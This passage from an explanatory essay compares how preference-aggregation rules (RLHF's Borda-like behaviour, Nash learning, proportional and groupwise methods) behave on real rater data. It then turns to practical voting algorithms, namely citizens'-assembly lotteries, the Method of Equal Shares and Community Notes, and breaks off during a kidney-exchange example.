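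$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a rater prefers π's answer to π′'s. It equals one half plus half the expected margin, so without a drift penalty the solution is a maximal lottery. In practice, training compares answers from different versions of the model and makes the winning answers more likely. Unlike a reward model, the preference model can represent a cycle because it compares answers directly.

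The proof that Nash learning reaches the best possible guarantee is short. Write W for average welfare. Gölz and colleagues show that for any two policies,

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \eta\Big(\tfrac14\,W(\pi) - \ell\,W(\pi')\Big), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12}{\eta}$$

The ¼ is the slope of σ at its steepest point, and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and η. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every opponent, including the policy with the highest welfare. When π′ is that policy, the left-hand side of the inequality is at least zero, so the highest welfare is at most 1/(4ℓ) times the Nash policy's. This ratio equals the lower limit given earlier, about η/2. A Borda winner is guaranteed to do well only against the average opponent, so the proof for RLHF must use the inequality twice, which produces the square.

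The guarantee still holds with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, if the policy is compared only with policies that have drifted no further. It also holds however the developer chooses the pairs to compare, provided every pair appears, whereas RLHF has no such protection. Given Oko and colleagues' result, though, Nash learning's main advantage in the worst case is that its guarantee holds even when the comparisons are badly chosen.

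### An experiment with three colours

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the difference on Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B. They prompted it to choose a favourite colour from red, blue and green. For each population, they generated 2,048 comparisons from artificial raters, then trained one copy with standard RLHF and another with self-play preference optimization, a relative of Nash learning.

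| Population | RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Nearly always red | Nearly always blue |
| The same people without green | Nearly always blue | Nearly always blue |
| An evenly balanced cycle | Always green | Each colour about a third of the time |

Borda count predicts the reversal when green disappears. In the cycle, the colours were tied, and RLHF produced green only because of chance differences in training. The experiment confirms that the theory describes how these algorithms affect a real language model. But it used one prompt, three one-word answers and plenty of data on every pair, so it doesn't show that users would prefer a model trained this way.

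### The case against random answers

A developer who knew how much people valued each answer would have no welfare reason to randomize. A lottery's welfare is a weighted average of its answers' welfare, so it can't exceed that of the best answer. Maximal lotteries are useful because developers lack this information, and the case for them weakens as developers learn more about how strongly people prefer each answer.

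Randomized voting rules also do not necessarily give a minority any influence. When 51% of people prefer one of two answers and 49% prefer the other, Nash learning without a drift penalty always gives the majority's answer, as does RLHF without the penalty. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* adds that this outcome is fragile, since raising an answer's support from 49.9% to 50.1% means the model goes from never giving it to always giving it.

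When the lottery does randomize, each user still receives one answer, so the answers are balanced only across many conversations. That may be fine for story ideas, where Halpern and colleagues see value in a model that doesn't keep repeating its few highest-scoring outputs. Randomizing is much harder to defend for medical advice, where one of the answers may be unsafe. If an answer has a 10% chance of being selected, a user who keeps asking has a 90% chance of seeing it within 22 attempts. A developer can exclude unsafe answers first, but that is the most important decision, and the voting rule plays no part in it.

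A model can often reflect disagreement among people without randomizing. Halpern and colleagues list several options, including presenting a range of views in one reply, writing a statement that most people can accept, and matching the answer to the user's stated preference. These work best for questions the model can discuss and are less useful when it must either carry out a request or refuse.

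### Proportional alternatives

Some developers may want randomness so that the policy sometimes gives the answers minorities prefer. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes an axiom called population-proportional alignment, which requires that if a share w of raters rank an answer first, the policy gives that answer a probability of at least αw, where α is above 0 and at most 1. Random dictatorship achieves an α of 1, but it requires people's first choices, which can't always be determined from pairwise shares.

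Everyone who ranks an answer first prefers it to every other answer, so their share of the population can't be larger than the answer's lowest share in any pairwise vote. In Mishra's cycle these limits are 30%, 45% and 25%. They add up to 100%, so they must be the exact shares of first choices. If three answers tie in every pairwise vote, each limit is 50% and the total is 150%. Scaling the limits down to add up to 100% gives each answer a one-third chance of being chosen, which is at least two-thirds of the share of people who rank it first.

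*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* works out what share of people could rank each option first, given the comparisons, and builds a policy close to those shares. It also limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, so no group smaller than the whole population can make its favourite certain to be chosen. An adjustable setting moves the policy gradually from proportional shares towards the Condorcet winner. But the proportionality axiom covers only first choices, so it doesn't guarantee any probability to a compromise that everyone ranks second.

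Giving different groups different answers avoids some of these conflicts. Suppose half the users assign a value of 1 to answer A and 0 to answer B, and the other half do the reverse. Any single lottery over A and B gives an average welfare of 0.5, while giving each half its preferred answer gives 1. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) designed a method that learns from one comparison per user and achieves the η/2 guarantee for every group on a list at once, even when the groups overlap. The data needed grows only slowly with the number of groups, but the total sample must be larger when groups are small.

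They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six groups defined by traits such as age, expertise and having children. For each method, they divided the welfare each group would get from its best single lottery by the welfare it received, then averaged the worst group's ratio over many runs, so a lower ratio is better. The new method's ratio was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning and 1.12 for serving a coffee completely at random. Nash learning raised average welfare compared with random coffee but lowered it for several groups. The new method can protect a group only if the developer has listed it in advance and can tell whether an arriving user belongs to it.

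## Whether the failures appear in real preference data

Most of the failures described so far come from proofs and constructed examples, while chatbots trained with RLHF have been very successful. Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works so well if it violates axioms that voting theorists regard as basic. They answer that developers usually collect labels in a way that makes RLHF satisfy two of those axioms.

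### One label per comparison

Xiao and colleagues assume that exactly one person labels each pair of answers to a prompt. An answer's Borda score is then the number of comparisons it won, so Borda count gives the same ranking as the Copeland rule. Reward learning ranks answers by Borda count, so an answer that won all its comparisons gets the highest reward. If the results are consistent with a single ranking, the reward model reproduces that ranking.

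Each "majority" in this result is a single person. In the colour example, blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. Suppose a developer asks one randomly chosen person about each pair:

| Recorded labels | Probability | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| Blue wins both its comparisons | 36% | Blue |
| Red wins both its comparisons | 40% | Red |
| Blue beats red, red beats green, green beats blue | 24% | All three tie |

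The theorem holds in every row, but the population's Condorcet winner comes first only 36% of the time. The last row also violates unanimity on the recorded labels, because everyone who compared blue with red chose blue, yet the two get the same reward. Xiao and colleagues accept this failure because no rule can satisfy unanimity when the labels form a cycle.

OpenAI's contractors each ranked all the answers they saw for a prompt, which prevents cycles in one contractor's labels. But if only one contractor ranks the answers to a prompt, the labels reflect that person's preferences alone, so blue would come first 60% of the time and red 40%, depending on who ranked them. If different people label different pairs, cycles can occur again. With nine answers and evenly split opinions on every pair, the chance that any answer wins all eight of its comparisons is 3.5%.

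A single rater's label often differs from the majority view. Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If that rate holds across their data, between 16% and 27% of single labels differ from what most raters would choose. The lower figure applies if raters split about 84 to 16 on every pair of responses, and the higher one if they are unanimous on some pairs and almost evenly split on the rest.

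A reward model also learns from many prompts at once. Suppose 1,000 similar prompts each have three styles of answer, and people's preferences among the styles divide as they do among the colours. With one label per pair, the assumption holds for every prompt. But a reward model that can distinguish the styles will learn from the pooled labels, which divide in about the same proportions as the population. It will therefore rank the style corresponding to red first, as Borda count does.

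Xiao and colleagues support their assumption by noting that a second label would double the cost and by citing OpenAI's description of its procedure, but they don't test it by counting labels in a dataset. They also call RLHF's agreement with the two axioms largely incidental, and recommend majority labels for developers who collect several labels per comparison. Their theorem shows that standard training respects the labels it receives, but not that this is why RLHF works well. It could also work well because raters mostly agree, or because their disagreements fit the Bradley-Terry model, in which case Borda count and majority vote give the same ranking.

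### How likely cycles are

The same five researchers had earlier reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025). They proved that if at least three raters rank the answers at random, majority cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows. No reward model can reproduce these cycles.

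A simple version of the argument uses three raters who are equally likely to give any ranking. They can rank three answers in 216 ways, 12 of which produce a cycle, so the chance is 5.6%. A longer list of n answers contains n/3 separate groups of three (rounded down), each with its own 5.6% chance. The probability of at least one cycle is therefore at least

$$1-\left(\tfrac{17}{18}\right)^{\lfloor n/3\rfloor}$$

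The formula gives 16% for nine answers, 85% for 100 and 99.7% for 300. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, too few for a cycle to be nearly certain under the formula. Liu and colleagues reply that a language model can generate an unlimited number of answers.

In this result, cycles become certain as the number of answers grows, but Dong and colleagues describe it as if more raters made them certain. With three answers and completely random rankings, going from three raters to an unlimited number raises the chance of a cycle only from 5.6% to 8.8%.

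In the more general version of the theorem, each answer has a weight, and better answers have higher weights. A rater picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. Adding raters can then make cycles disappear. If three answers have weights of 4, 2 and 1, three raters produce a cycle 2.5% of the time, while 101 raters produce one less than 0.1% of the time. The probability that a rater prefers one answer to another is the first answer's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley-Terry model, so a reward model could represent the population's preferences perfectly. The cycles come from asking a small panel about many answers, and don't show that the population's values are cyclic.

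The theorem also requires the weights to stay within fixed limits, so even the worst answer has some minimum chance of beating the best. The theorem would not cover a list that grew only by adding worse and worse answers.

A cycle doesn't always affect which answer wins, either. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. They therefore also study the chance that a Condorcet winner exists. With three raters, that chance is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of answers, so a list 100 times as long makes a winner about a tenth as likely. This decline is much slower than the rise in the chance of a cycle toward certainty.

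Real elections look very different from this model. *BallotRank* (2026), which proposes a new voting method, examined 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States and found a Condorcet winner in all but two. But only 73.6% of 22,309 polls from a free online voting service had one. Those polls varied widely in their numbers of voters and options, and some may have lacked a winner because of ties. Neither the elections nor the polls measured preferences about AI answers, but reward training may resemble the polls more, since a few raters often judge answers that differ only slightly.

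### How often raters disagree

Two datasets in which several people judged each pair of AI answers give a better idea of how much people disagree. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgments behind both datasets, which had previously been public only in combined form.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers | About 10,000 | About 12,000 |
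| Raters per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Pairs on which raters disagreed | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with strong preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |

The third row leaves out pairs on which every rater reported a tie or only a slight preference. The original release of HelpSteer2 had also removed pairs with high disagreement, so anyone who used only that release would have underestimated how much raters differed.

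These rates depend on the number of raters. If 90% of people prefer one answer, a random group of four will disagree 34% of the time, and a group of ten 65% of the time. The 39% for MultiPref is therefore compatible with large majorities on most pairs. The share of pairs with strong preferences on both sides is better evidence of real conflict, though one careless rater can put a pair in that category.

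Zhang and colleagues trained standard reward models with 8 billion parameters and tested them on 500 examples from each dataset. The models favoured one answer about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even after training on every rater's label. An ideal Bradley-Terry fit would give a smaller reward gap when raters split 60–40 than when they split 90–10, so these models did worse than the theory predicts.

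PRISM, the dataset that records its raters' demographics, is less useful for measuring disagreement. Its participants held their own conversations with AI models, so different people seldom judged the same answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a newer dataset, Community Alignment, in which at least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts. The median participant completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, so researchers can also learn more about each person.

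### Looking for cycles and reversed majorities

MultiPref and HelpSteer2 can't show how often cycles occur, because a cycle needs at least three answers to one prompt and these datasets compare two. With only two answers, Borda count can't reverse a majority either.

Dong and colleagues did use real data with more options, including ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgments of chatbot dialogues. They measured how much of a reward model's loss came from preferences that no single set of scores could reproduce. That loss doesn't measure how often cycles occur, because it can arise without a cycle. In the colour example, the majorities form the ranking blue, red, green, but no set of scores reproduces all three shares.

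Nasipuri and colleagues came closest to measuring reversed majorities. They fit a linear Bradley-Terry model to rankings of AI-written statements, and it reversed about 23% of the majority preferences that were not unanimous. This rate is high, but it reflects both the voting rule and the restriction of rewards to weighted sums of features. Testing the voting rule alone would require giving each statement its own reward, fitting the model to the same rankings, and counting how often it ranked a statement other than the Condorcet winner first.

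### Raters who disagree with themselves

Some disagreement between raters may come from people who would answer differently if asked again. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine the answers. They looked for cases where one person had rated two nearly identical items, and counted the ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

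In PRISM, 136 of 683 such pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, the figure was 240 of 673 (35.7%). The PluriHarms figure overstates inconsistency because four of the seven pairs of prompts differed in how harmful they were. For the three pairs with the same meaning, the two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29.2% of 281 observations, and by more than 30 points in 16.7%. One person rated the harm of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

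Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had given very different scores to the same exchange. They attributed 25 to people having no real preference, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, 4 to problems such as careless reading, and 1 to a real but unsettled view. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. On value-laden subjects, most cases involved opinions formed on the spot. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and may have found it balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Because the researchers selected only inconsistent ratings, the 44 cases illustrate the kinds of inconsistency but can't establish how common each kind is.

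The figures also don't show how often people would reverse a choice between two answers, because someone who scores everything 20 points higher on one day than another still ranks the answers in the same order. PRISM's participants also scored several models' replies together, so a greeting may have received a low score because it appeared beside better ones.

To find out how much of the disagreement between raters comes from individual inconsistency, a developer would need to compare how often two raters agree with how often one rater gives the same answer twice. If both rates were 73%, the data would show no lasting differences between raters. If raters agreed with themselves 95% of the time, most of the disagreement would come from lasting differences. Ghafouri and colleagues' figures can't settle this, because they concern ratings rather than choices and don't include a comparable rate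 of disagreement between raters.

A developer who removes inconsistent raters is again deciding whose views count. With the PluriHarms ratings, this choice makes the model more cautious, because the more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Filtering out the less consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this could be an effect of the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve the reward model.

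### Where the rule can change the outcome

Borda count and majority vote can disagree only if a prompt has at least three different answers and raters are divided over them. The reasons for disagreement indicate which prompts these are likely to be. Zhang and colleagues read samples of the contested pairs and recorded the causes, often more than one per pair:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
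|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Choice between two refusals | 20% | 0% |

The remedy for errors is usually better checking rather than a different voting rule. People may have no preference about greetings for any rule to represent. Length is different because people can have lasting preferences about it and a model can write answers of any length. Suppose three of five raters prefer a long answer, then a medium one, then a short one, while the other two prefer medium, then short, then long. As in the colour example, which has the same rankings, majority vote chooses the long answer and Borda count the medium one. The rules disagree even though there is no cycle and the preferences are single-peaked.

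The choice of rule matters more when a request may be unsafe. Suppose 55% of raters want the model to comply, 45% want it to refuse, and everyone prefers a refusal with an explanation to a blunt one. Complying beats each refusal by majority vote, so a reward model trained on majority labels ranks it first. Under Borda count, complying scores 1.10 and the explained refusal scores 1.45, because every rater ranks the explained refusal above the blunt one. A developer who switched from individual labels to majority labels would change the model's preferred response from refusing to complying, even with the same rater preferences.

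## Voting algorithms in public use

Few AI developers have deliberately chosen a voting rule, but some public bodies and online platforms have. Organisers of citizens' assemblies use algorithms to pick members by lot. A few towns in Poland and Switzerland have used a proportional voting rule to divide public money. The social network X uses a statistical model of its users' disagreements to decide which corrections to display. These cases give some evidence of whether the properties theorists prove are useful in practice.

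### Choosing a citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly is a panel of randomly chosen residents who discuss a policy question and make recommendations. Organisers invite thousands of people at random, but typically only 2% to 5% volunteer, and some groups, such as college graduates, volunteer more than others. Organisers therefore set quotas, for example 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40. Quotas make it impossible to give every volunteer the same chance of selection, because people from groups with few volunteers need a better one.

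*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) works out how close to equal volunteers' chances of selection can be. In its smallest example, five people volunteer for three seats, and the quotas require one old member, two young ones and at least one of each sex. Equal chances would be 60% each. But only Bob and Ella are old, so their chances must add up to 100%, and the fairest lottery gives them 50% each. The three young volunteers compete for two seats and get 67% each. LEGACY, an algorithm that the UK's Sortition Foundation used at the time, gives Bob 67% and Ella 33%.

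LEGACY fills the seats one at a time, trying at each step to avoid breaking a quota later. Its replacement, LEXIMIN, instead calculates a lottery over complete panels. If λ_P is the probability of drawing panel P, a volunteer's chance is the total probability of the panels that include them, and LEXIMIN begins by making the lowest chance as high as possible:

$$\max_{\lambda}\;\min_{i}\;\sum_{P\,\ni\, i}\lambda_P$$

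The algorithm raises the lowest selection chance among volunteers as far as possible, then does the same for the second-lowest chance, and so on. A large pool has too many valid panels to list, so the algorithm starts with a few, finds the fairest lottery over them, and searches for another valid panel that would improve the lottery. It repeats this until no such panel exists. Flanigan and colleagues prove that no other method that meets the same quotas can give the volunteer least likely to be chosen a better chance.

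They compared the two algorithms on data from ten real assemblies. These are four of them:

| Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance, LEGACY | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | 0.03% or less | 2.6% |
| 825 | 75 | 9.1% | 0.03% or less | 2.4% |
| 321 | 30 | 9.3% | 0.03% or less | 4.7% |
| 70 | 24 | 34.3% | 14.9% or less | 20.0% |

In nine of the ten assemblies, LEGACY gave at least one volunteer almost no chance of selection. These volunteers tended to belong to several groups whose members volunteer often. By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation had used LEXIMIN to select more than 40 panels. For an assembly in Michigan, organisers converted the lottery into 1,000 numbered panels and drew the three digits of the winning number live. A volunteer on 47 of the panels could see that their chance of selection was 4.7%.

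Axioms contributed little to this success. Flanigan and colleagues report that measuring fairness and maximising it was more useful than the axiomatic method, because most standard axioms failed to separate good algorithms from bad ones. The quotas usually make it impossible to guarantee that no volunteer would prefer another's chance of selection. Every algorithm satisfies Pareto efficiency, since the chances always add up to the number of seats, so one person can gain only if another loses. One axiom does distinguish the two algorithms. It requires that each of n volunteers has a chance of at least 1/n, provided they fit on some valid panel. In the pool of 1,727, this minimum is 0.06%, which LEGACY fails to provide. LEXIMIN gives everyone at least 45 times as much, so the axiom's minimum is far below what an organiser can achieve.

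The optimality proof also covers only the chosen measure of fairness. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) describes two weaknesses of LEXIMIN, which Gölz had helped to design. Volunteers report their own characteristics, and in a large pool, someone who lies about theirs can raise their chance of selection to nearly 100%. LEXIMIN also draws from a small set of panels, which tend to contain fewer different combinations of characteristics than they could.

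Their alternative, MAXENTROPY, gives every valid panel the same probability. They found this easy to explain to politicians, because it is equivalent to drawing whole panels at random until one meets the quotas. A faster algorithm gets the same result, and it found panels for 78 of 86 real selection problems. Its panels scored about 11% higher than LEXIMIN's on the number of different combinations of characteristics. But the volunteer least likely to be selected had an average chance of 3.4%, compared with 8.0% under LEXIMIN. Organisers therefore have to choose between more diverse panels and a higher minimum chance, although a slower method from the same researchers aims for both.

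### The Method of Equal Shares

In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects and vote on which the city should fund. Most cities fund the projects with the most votes until the money runs out, so one large group can decide how to spend the entire budget. The Method of Equal Shares instead gives each voter an equal share of the budget as virtual money. It works much like the rule that Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues used to choose viewpoints for a chatbot.

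A project wins only if its supporters can pay for it. *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (2024) states the payment rule as

$$\text{cost}(c)=\sum_i \min\big(b_i,\;\rho\,u_i(c)\big)$$

where bᵢ is the money voter i has left and uᵢ(c) is the value of project c to that voter. The number ρ is the price per unit of value, and the method repeatedly picks the affordable project with the lowest ρ. If a project's value to each supporter equals its cost, and all of them can pay an equal part, ρ is 1 divided by the number of supporters. The most popular affordable project therefore comes first.

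Suppose ten voters divide a budget of 100,000, so each has 10,000.

| Project | Cost | Supporters | Most votes first | Equal Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports hall | 70,000 | Voters 1–6 | Wins | Loses |
| Playground | 30,000 | Voters 1–5 | Wins | Wins |
| Library | 28,000 | Voters 7–10 | Loses | Wins |
| Trees | 15,000 | Voters 1–3 | Loses | Wins after a top-up |
| Garden | 9,000 | Voters 7–9 | Loses | Wins |

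The hall's six supporters have only 60,000 in total, so the method skips it. The playground's supporters pay 6,000 each and the library's pay 7,000 each. Voters 1 to 3 then have 4,000 each, which is too little for the trees, while voters 7 to 9 have exactly enough for the garden. This leaves 33,000 of the budget unspent.

In real elections, the method spends only 45% of the budget on average. A common remedy is to increase everyone's virtual money gradually and rerun the method until the winners would cost more than the real budget. In the example, the trees win once each voter has 11,000. At 11,667 the hall would become affordable, but the hall, library and garden together would cost 107,000, so the previous result stands. Only voter 6 gets nothing, whereas funding the projects with the most votes would have left four voters with nothing.

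The method's designers proved that it satisfies a proportionality axiom called extended justified representation. Roughly, if a group's share of the budget could pay for projects that all its members support, at least one member must end up about as well off as those projects would have made them. The library's four supporters are such a group, with 40,000 between them. But the axiom only protects groups that agree on something affordable, so it doesn't protect voter 6.

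### What happened in Wieliczka, Świecie and Aarau

The Polish town of Wieliczka was the first to use the method, in April 2023. *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (Flis, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2023) reports that 6,586 residents voted on how to spend one million złoty, about 151 złoty each. Top-ups raised each voter's virtual money to 313 złoty, and 30 of the 64 projects won. Under this method, 18% of voters got none of the projects they voted for, compared with 28% if the town had funded the projects with the most votes. The researchers also published explanations for projects that narrowly lost, including one that needed 50,000 złoty when its supporters had 49,998 left after paying for other projects.

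Experience rather than the axiom led to two changes in how the method was used. About half of Wieliczka's voters had chosen only one project, which made them hard to satisfy, so Świecie, another Polish town, required everyone to choose at least three when it adopted the method that September. *Świecie 2023* describes the second change, which excluded any project whose share of voters was less than a third of its share of the budget. One project cost 48.2% of the budget, so it needed the support of 16.1% of voters, but it received only 14.7%.

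*Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes a vote in the Swiss town of Aarau in which each voter distributed ten points among at least three projects. The method chose 17 of the 33 projects, where the usual rule would have chosen seven. The town gave up a "wild bees' paradise", the third most popular project with support from 34% of voters, because it would have cost 40% of the budget. By the end of 2024 the town had completed nine of the winning projects, extended the deadline for five and found three impossible to carry out.

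Pournaras and colleagues surveyed residents before and after the vote. The share who preferred Equal Shares to the usual rule rose from 54% to 80%, and the share who found it fairer rose from 45% to 89%. Even supporters of the bee project tended to prefer Equal Shares. But the researchers had helped design the process they were evaluating. It is also hard to tell from the survey whether residents approved of proportionality or of the longer list of winners.

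People can evidently approve of a result without understanding the rule that produced it. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*, Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023) showed 180 students in Zurich two possible outcomes of a fictional budget, labelled only Method A and Method B. 87% considered the Equal Shares outcome fairer. Among the students who then received an explanation of the rules, only 49% said they understood Equal Shares well, compared with 87% for the usual rule.

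*An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) simulated Equal Shares on 35 real budgets and found that it helped a less satisfied minority but lowered average satisfaction. In Wieliczka, by contrast, the average voter got 1.61 of their chosen projects under Equal Shares, compared with 1.47 under the usual rule. The result can depend on whether satisfaction is measured by projects or money. In the worked example, Equal Shares raises the average number of winning projects a voter supports from 1.1 to 1.5 but lowers the money spent on those projects from 57,000 to 33,400.

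The method is not strategyproof either, although an article from the University of Warsaw describes it as resistant to manipulation. If voter 5 left the playground off their ballot, its other four supporters could still pay for it at 7,500 each. Voter 5 would get the playground and keep all their virtual money for something else.

### Community Notes

Community Notes, formerly called Birdwatch, lets users of X write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. If X simply displayed the notes with the highest average rating, the larger political camp could get its own notes displayed and block the other side's. Stanford's textbook chapter describes the model that X uses to prevent this. With i for the rater and j for the note, it is

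$$r_{ij}=\mu+\alpha_i+\beta_j+p_i\cdot q_j+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here μ is a general baseline, αᵢ is higher for raters who are generous to every note, and εᵢⱼ is noise. The term pᵢ·qⱼ is large when the rater's political position matches the note's slant. The term βⱼ is the note's appeal apart from political agreement. The platform displays the note if βⱼ reaches a threshold c.

Suppose 80% of raters belong to one camp, at position +1, and 20% to the other, at −1. Let μ be 0.2 and c be 0.4, and suppose every rater is equally generous.

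| Note | Larger camp's rating | Smaller camp's rating | Average rating | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Note A has the higher average, but the model attributes much of its support to slant. Only note B reaches the threshold.

This result depends on where the political scale has its zero. If the camps' positions were +0.4 and −1.6, so that the average rater stood at zero, the model would fit the same ratings equally well, but note A's β would be 0.6 and both notes would pass. To define broad appeal, the operator therefore needs both the formula and a rule that sets the scale, such as a penalty on large values when fitting the model, and that rule affects which notes people see.

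Community Notes relies on the assumption that its statistical model describes disagreement well, rather than on a theorem about fairness. In a test on artificial ratings in Stanford's chapter, a simplified version outperforms simple averaging by the most when notes have a strong slant. But the test generates those ratings from positions, slants and qualities like those in the model, so it can't show whether real raters behave as the model assumes.

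A false note can also pass if both camps share a misconception, as can happen with juries. An accurate note on a divisive subject may never pass because one camp keeps rating it unhelpful, which leaves the post uncorrected. The model also can't estimate β until it has ratings from both camps, and by then many people may have seen the post. A higher threshold would probably lengthen these delays and leave more posts uncorrected. Platforms therefore have to measure accuracy, speed and coverage, since the formula guarantees none of them.

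### Why organisations adopted them

Assembly organisers adopted LEXIMIN mainly because it better served their existing goal of equal chances of selection. Several practitioner groups had called for equal chances before the algorithm existed, and the comparison with LEGACY showed how far practice fell short of that goal. The researchers also provided free software and a website, so organisers could switch easily.

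Axioms mattered more to Equal Shares, which theorists designed to be proportional. The University of Warsaw's article promotes the method's fairness as mathematically guaranteed, and a researcher quoted there credits local governments with the decision to use it. According to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*, Aarau's campaign emphasised a more practical point to residents, that cheaper projects would need fewer votes to win. The town also had the support of three universities.

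Most cities have not adopted the method, despite the proof. Hundreds hold such votes, but *Election Results*, a list kept by the method's researchers, contains only three elections, all from 2023. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a later use, in which 38 residents divided 378,901 Swiss francs among 43 cultural projects with an adapted version. Changing the rule is politically difficult whatever axioms the new one satisfies, because the city has to tell supporters of expensive, popular projects that those projects would have won under the old one.

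X could adopt Community Notes on its own, without the consent of voters or a council. An AI developer is in much the same position. It could change its aggregation rule tomorrow, but it could drop the new rule just as easily if the results were inconvenient.

### What carries over to AI training

These systems work under conditions that AI training only partly shares:

| Condition | Assembly selection | Equal Shares | Community Notes | Reward training |
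|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known electorate | Volunteers from an invited population | Residents who vote | Users who rate notes | Known raters, but no agreed population behind them |
| Finite list of options | Valid panels | Projects on the ballot | Notes already written | No limit on possible answers |
| Published rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Seldom in full |
| Repeated use | Many assemblies | A few elections | Continuous | With each new model |
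| A way to check or object | A public lottery in Michigan | Explanations of narrow losses in Wieliczka | Further ratings | Very little |

Assembly selection is the easiest to transfer to AI training, because developers also have to choose people from a pool of volunteers. Sana, Wu and Wells have already used such an algorithm to choose raters. Equal chances of selection may matter less in AI training, however. A seat on an assembly is an opportunity to influence policy, and people can reasonably object to being shut out. For a labelling job, it may be more important that the chosen raters' views resemble those of the population. Most raters also work alone, whereas assembly members discuss the question before they decide.

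Equal Shares suits choosing a limited set of options, such as the principles in an AI constitution. It can't replace a reward model, because it selects from existing options and doesn't score new ones. Principles also don't have prices, so a developer could give each the same price, as Kraiczy and colleagues did with viewpoints, or charge more for principles that restrict the model more. Doubling a principle's price doubles the number of supporters it needs if each has the same amount to spend, so whoever sets the prices strongly influences the result.

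The Community Notes model is closer to reward training, since both turn many people's judgments into a score for a text. A developer could fit the same formula to raters' scores and use β as the reward, which would favour answers that appeal to opposing groups. But people with different views would have to rate the same answers, and a dataset with one label per comparison lacks such overlapping ratings. The developer would also need another model to predict β for new answers. A chatbot also has to give some reply, even though X can leave a post without a note when none is good enough.

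An AI model's decisions are also much harder to check. Anyone with Wieliczka's ballots can recalculate the winners and confirm that one project was two złoty short. A user who objects to a chatbot's answer can't trace it to particular ratings in this way, because the answer also depends on the starting model, the reward model's predictions and the strength of the drift penalty.

Developers could learn most from the repeated use of these systems. Świecie changed its ballot within five months because Wieliczka's published results showed what had gone wrong, and researchers found LEXIMIN's weaknesses partly by testing it on dozens of past selections. Developers release models often enough to learn in the same way, but they usually change the data, the starting model and the training method between releases, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the voting rule.

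## Automated decisions and AI models shaped by group input

Some decisions come too often or too fast for people to vote on each one. A food charity may have to decide where to send 100 donations in a day, and a driverless car with failed brakes has a fraction of a second to respond. Virtual democracy learns a model of each participant's preferences and uses the models' predicted votes to decide each new case. Like a reward model, it has to extend people's judgments to cases they haven't seen.

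*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers can combine people's judgments at different stages. They can pool everyone's answers and fit one model, as standard RLHF does and as a study of kidney exchanges did to set priorities among patients. They can learn a model for each person and average the models, as the designers of a driverless car system did. Or they can keep the models separate and have them vote on each decision, as a food charity's matching algorithm did.

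### Priorities for kidney patients

In a kidney exchange, patients who are incompatible with their own willing donors swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gives the most people a transplant, and often several sets tie. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) tested using the public's moral judgments to break these ties.

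They first asked 100 online workers which characteristics of patients a policy ought to consider. The most common answers were age (80 responses), health-related behaviour such as diet and drug use (53) and general health (44). The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its total. A new group of 289 workers then chose between imaginary patients who differed in age, in how much they drank before diagnosis, and in whether they had skin cancer in remission. This made eight types of patient, and everyone judged all 28 pairs. Freedman and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the 8,092 answers. These are four of the eight types:

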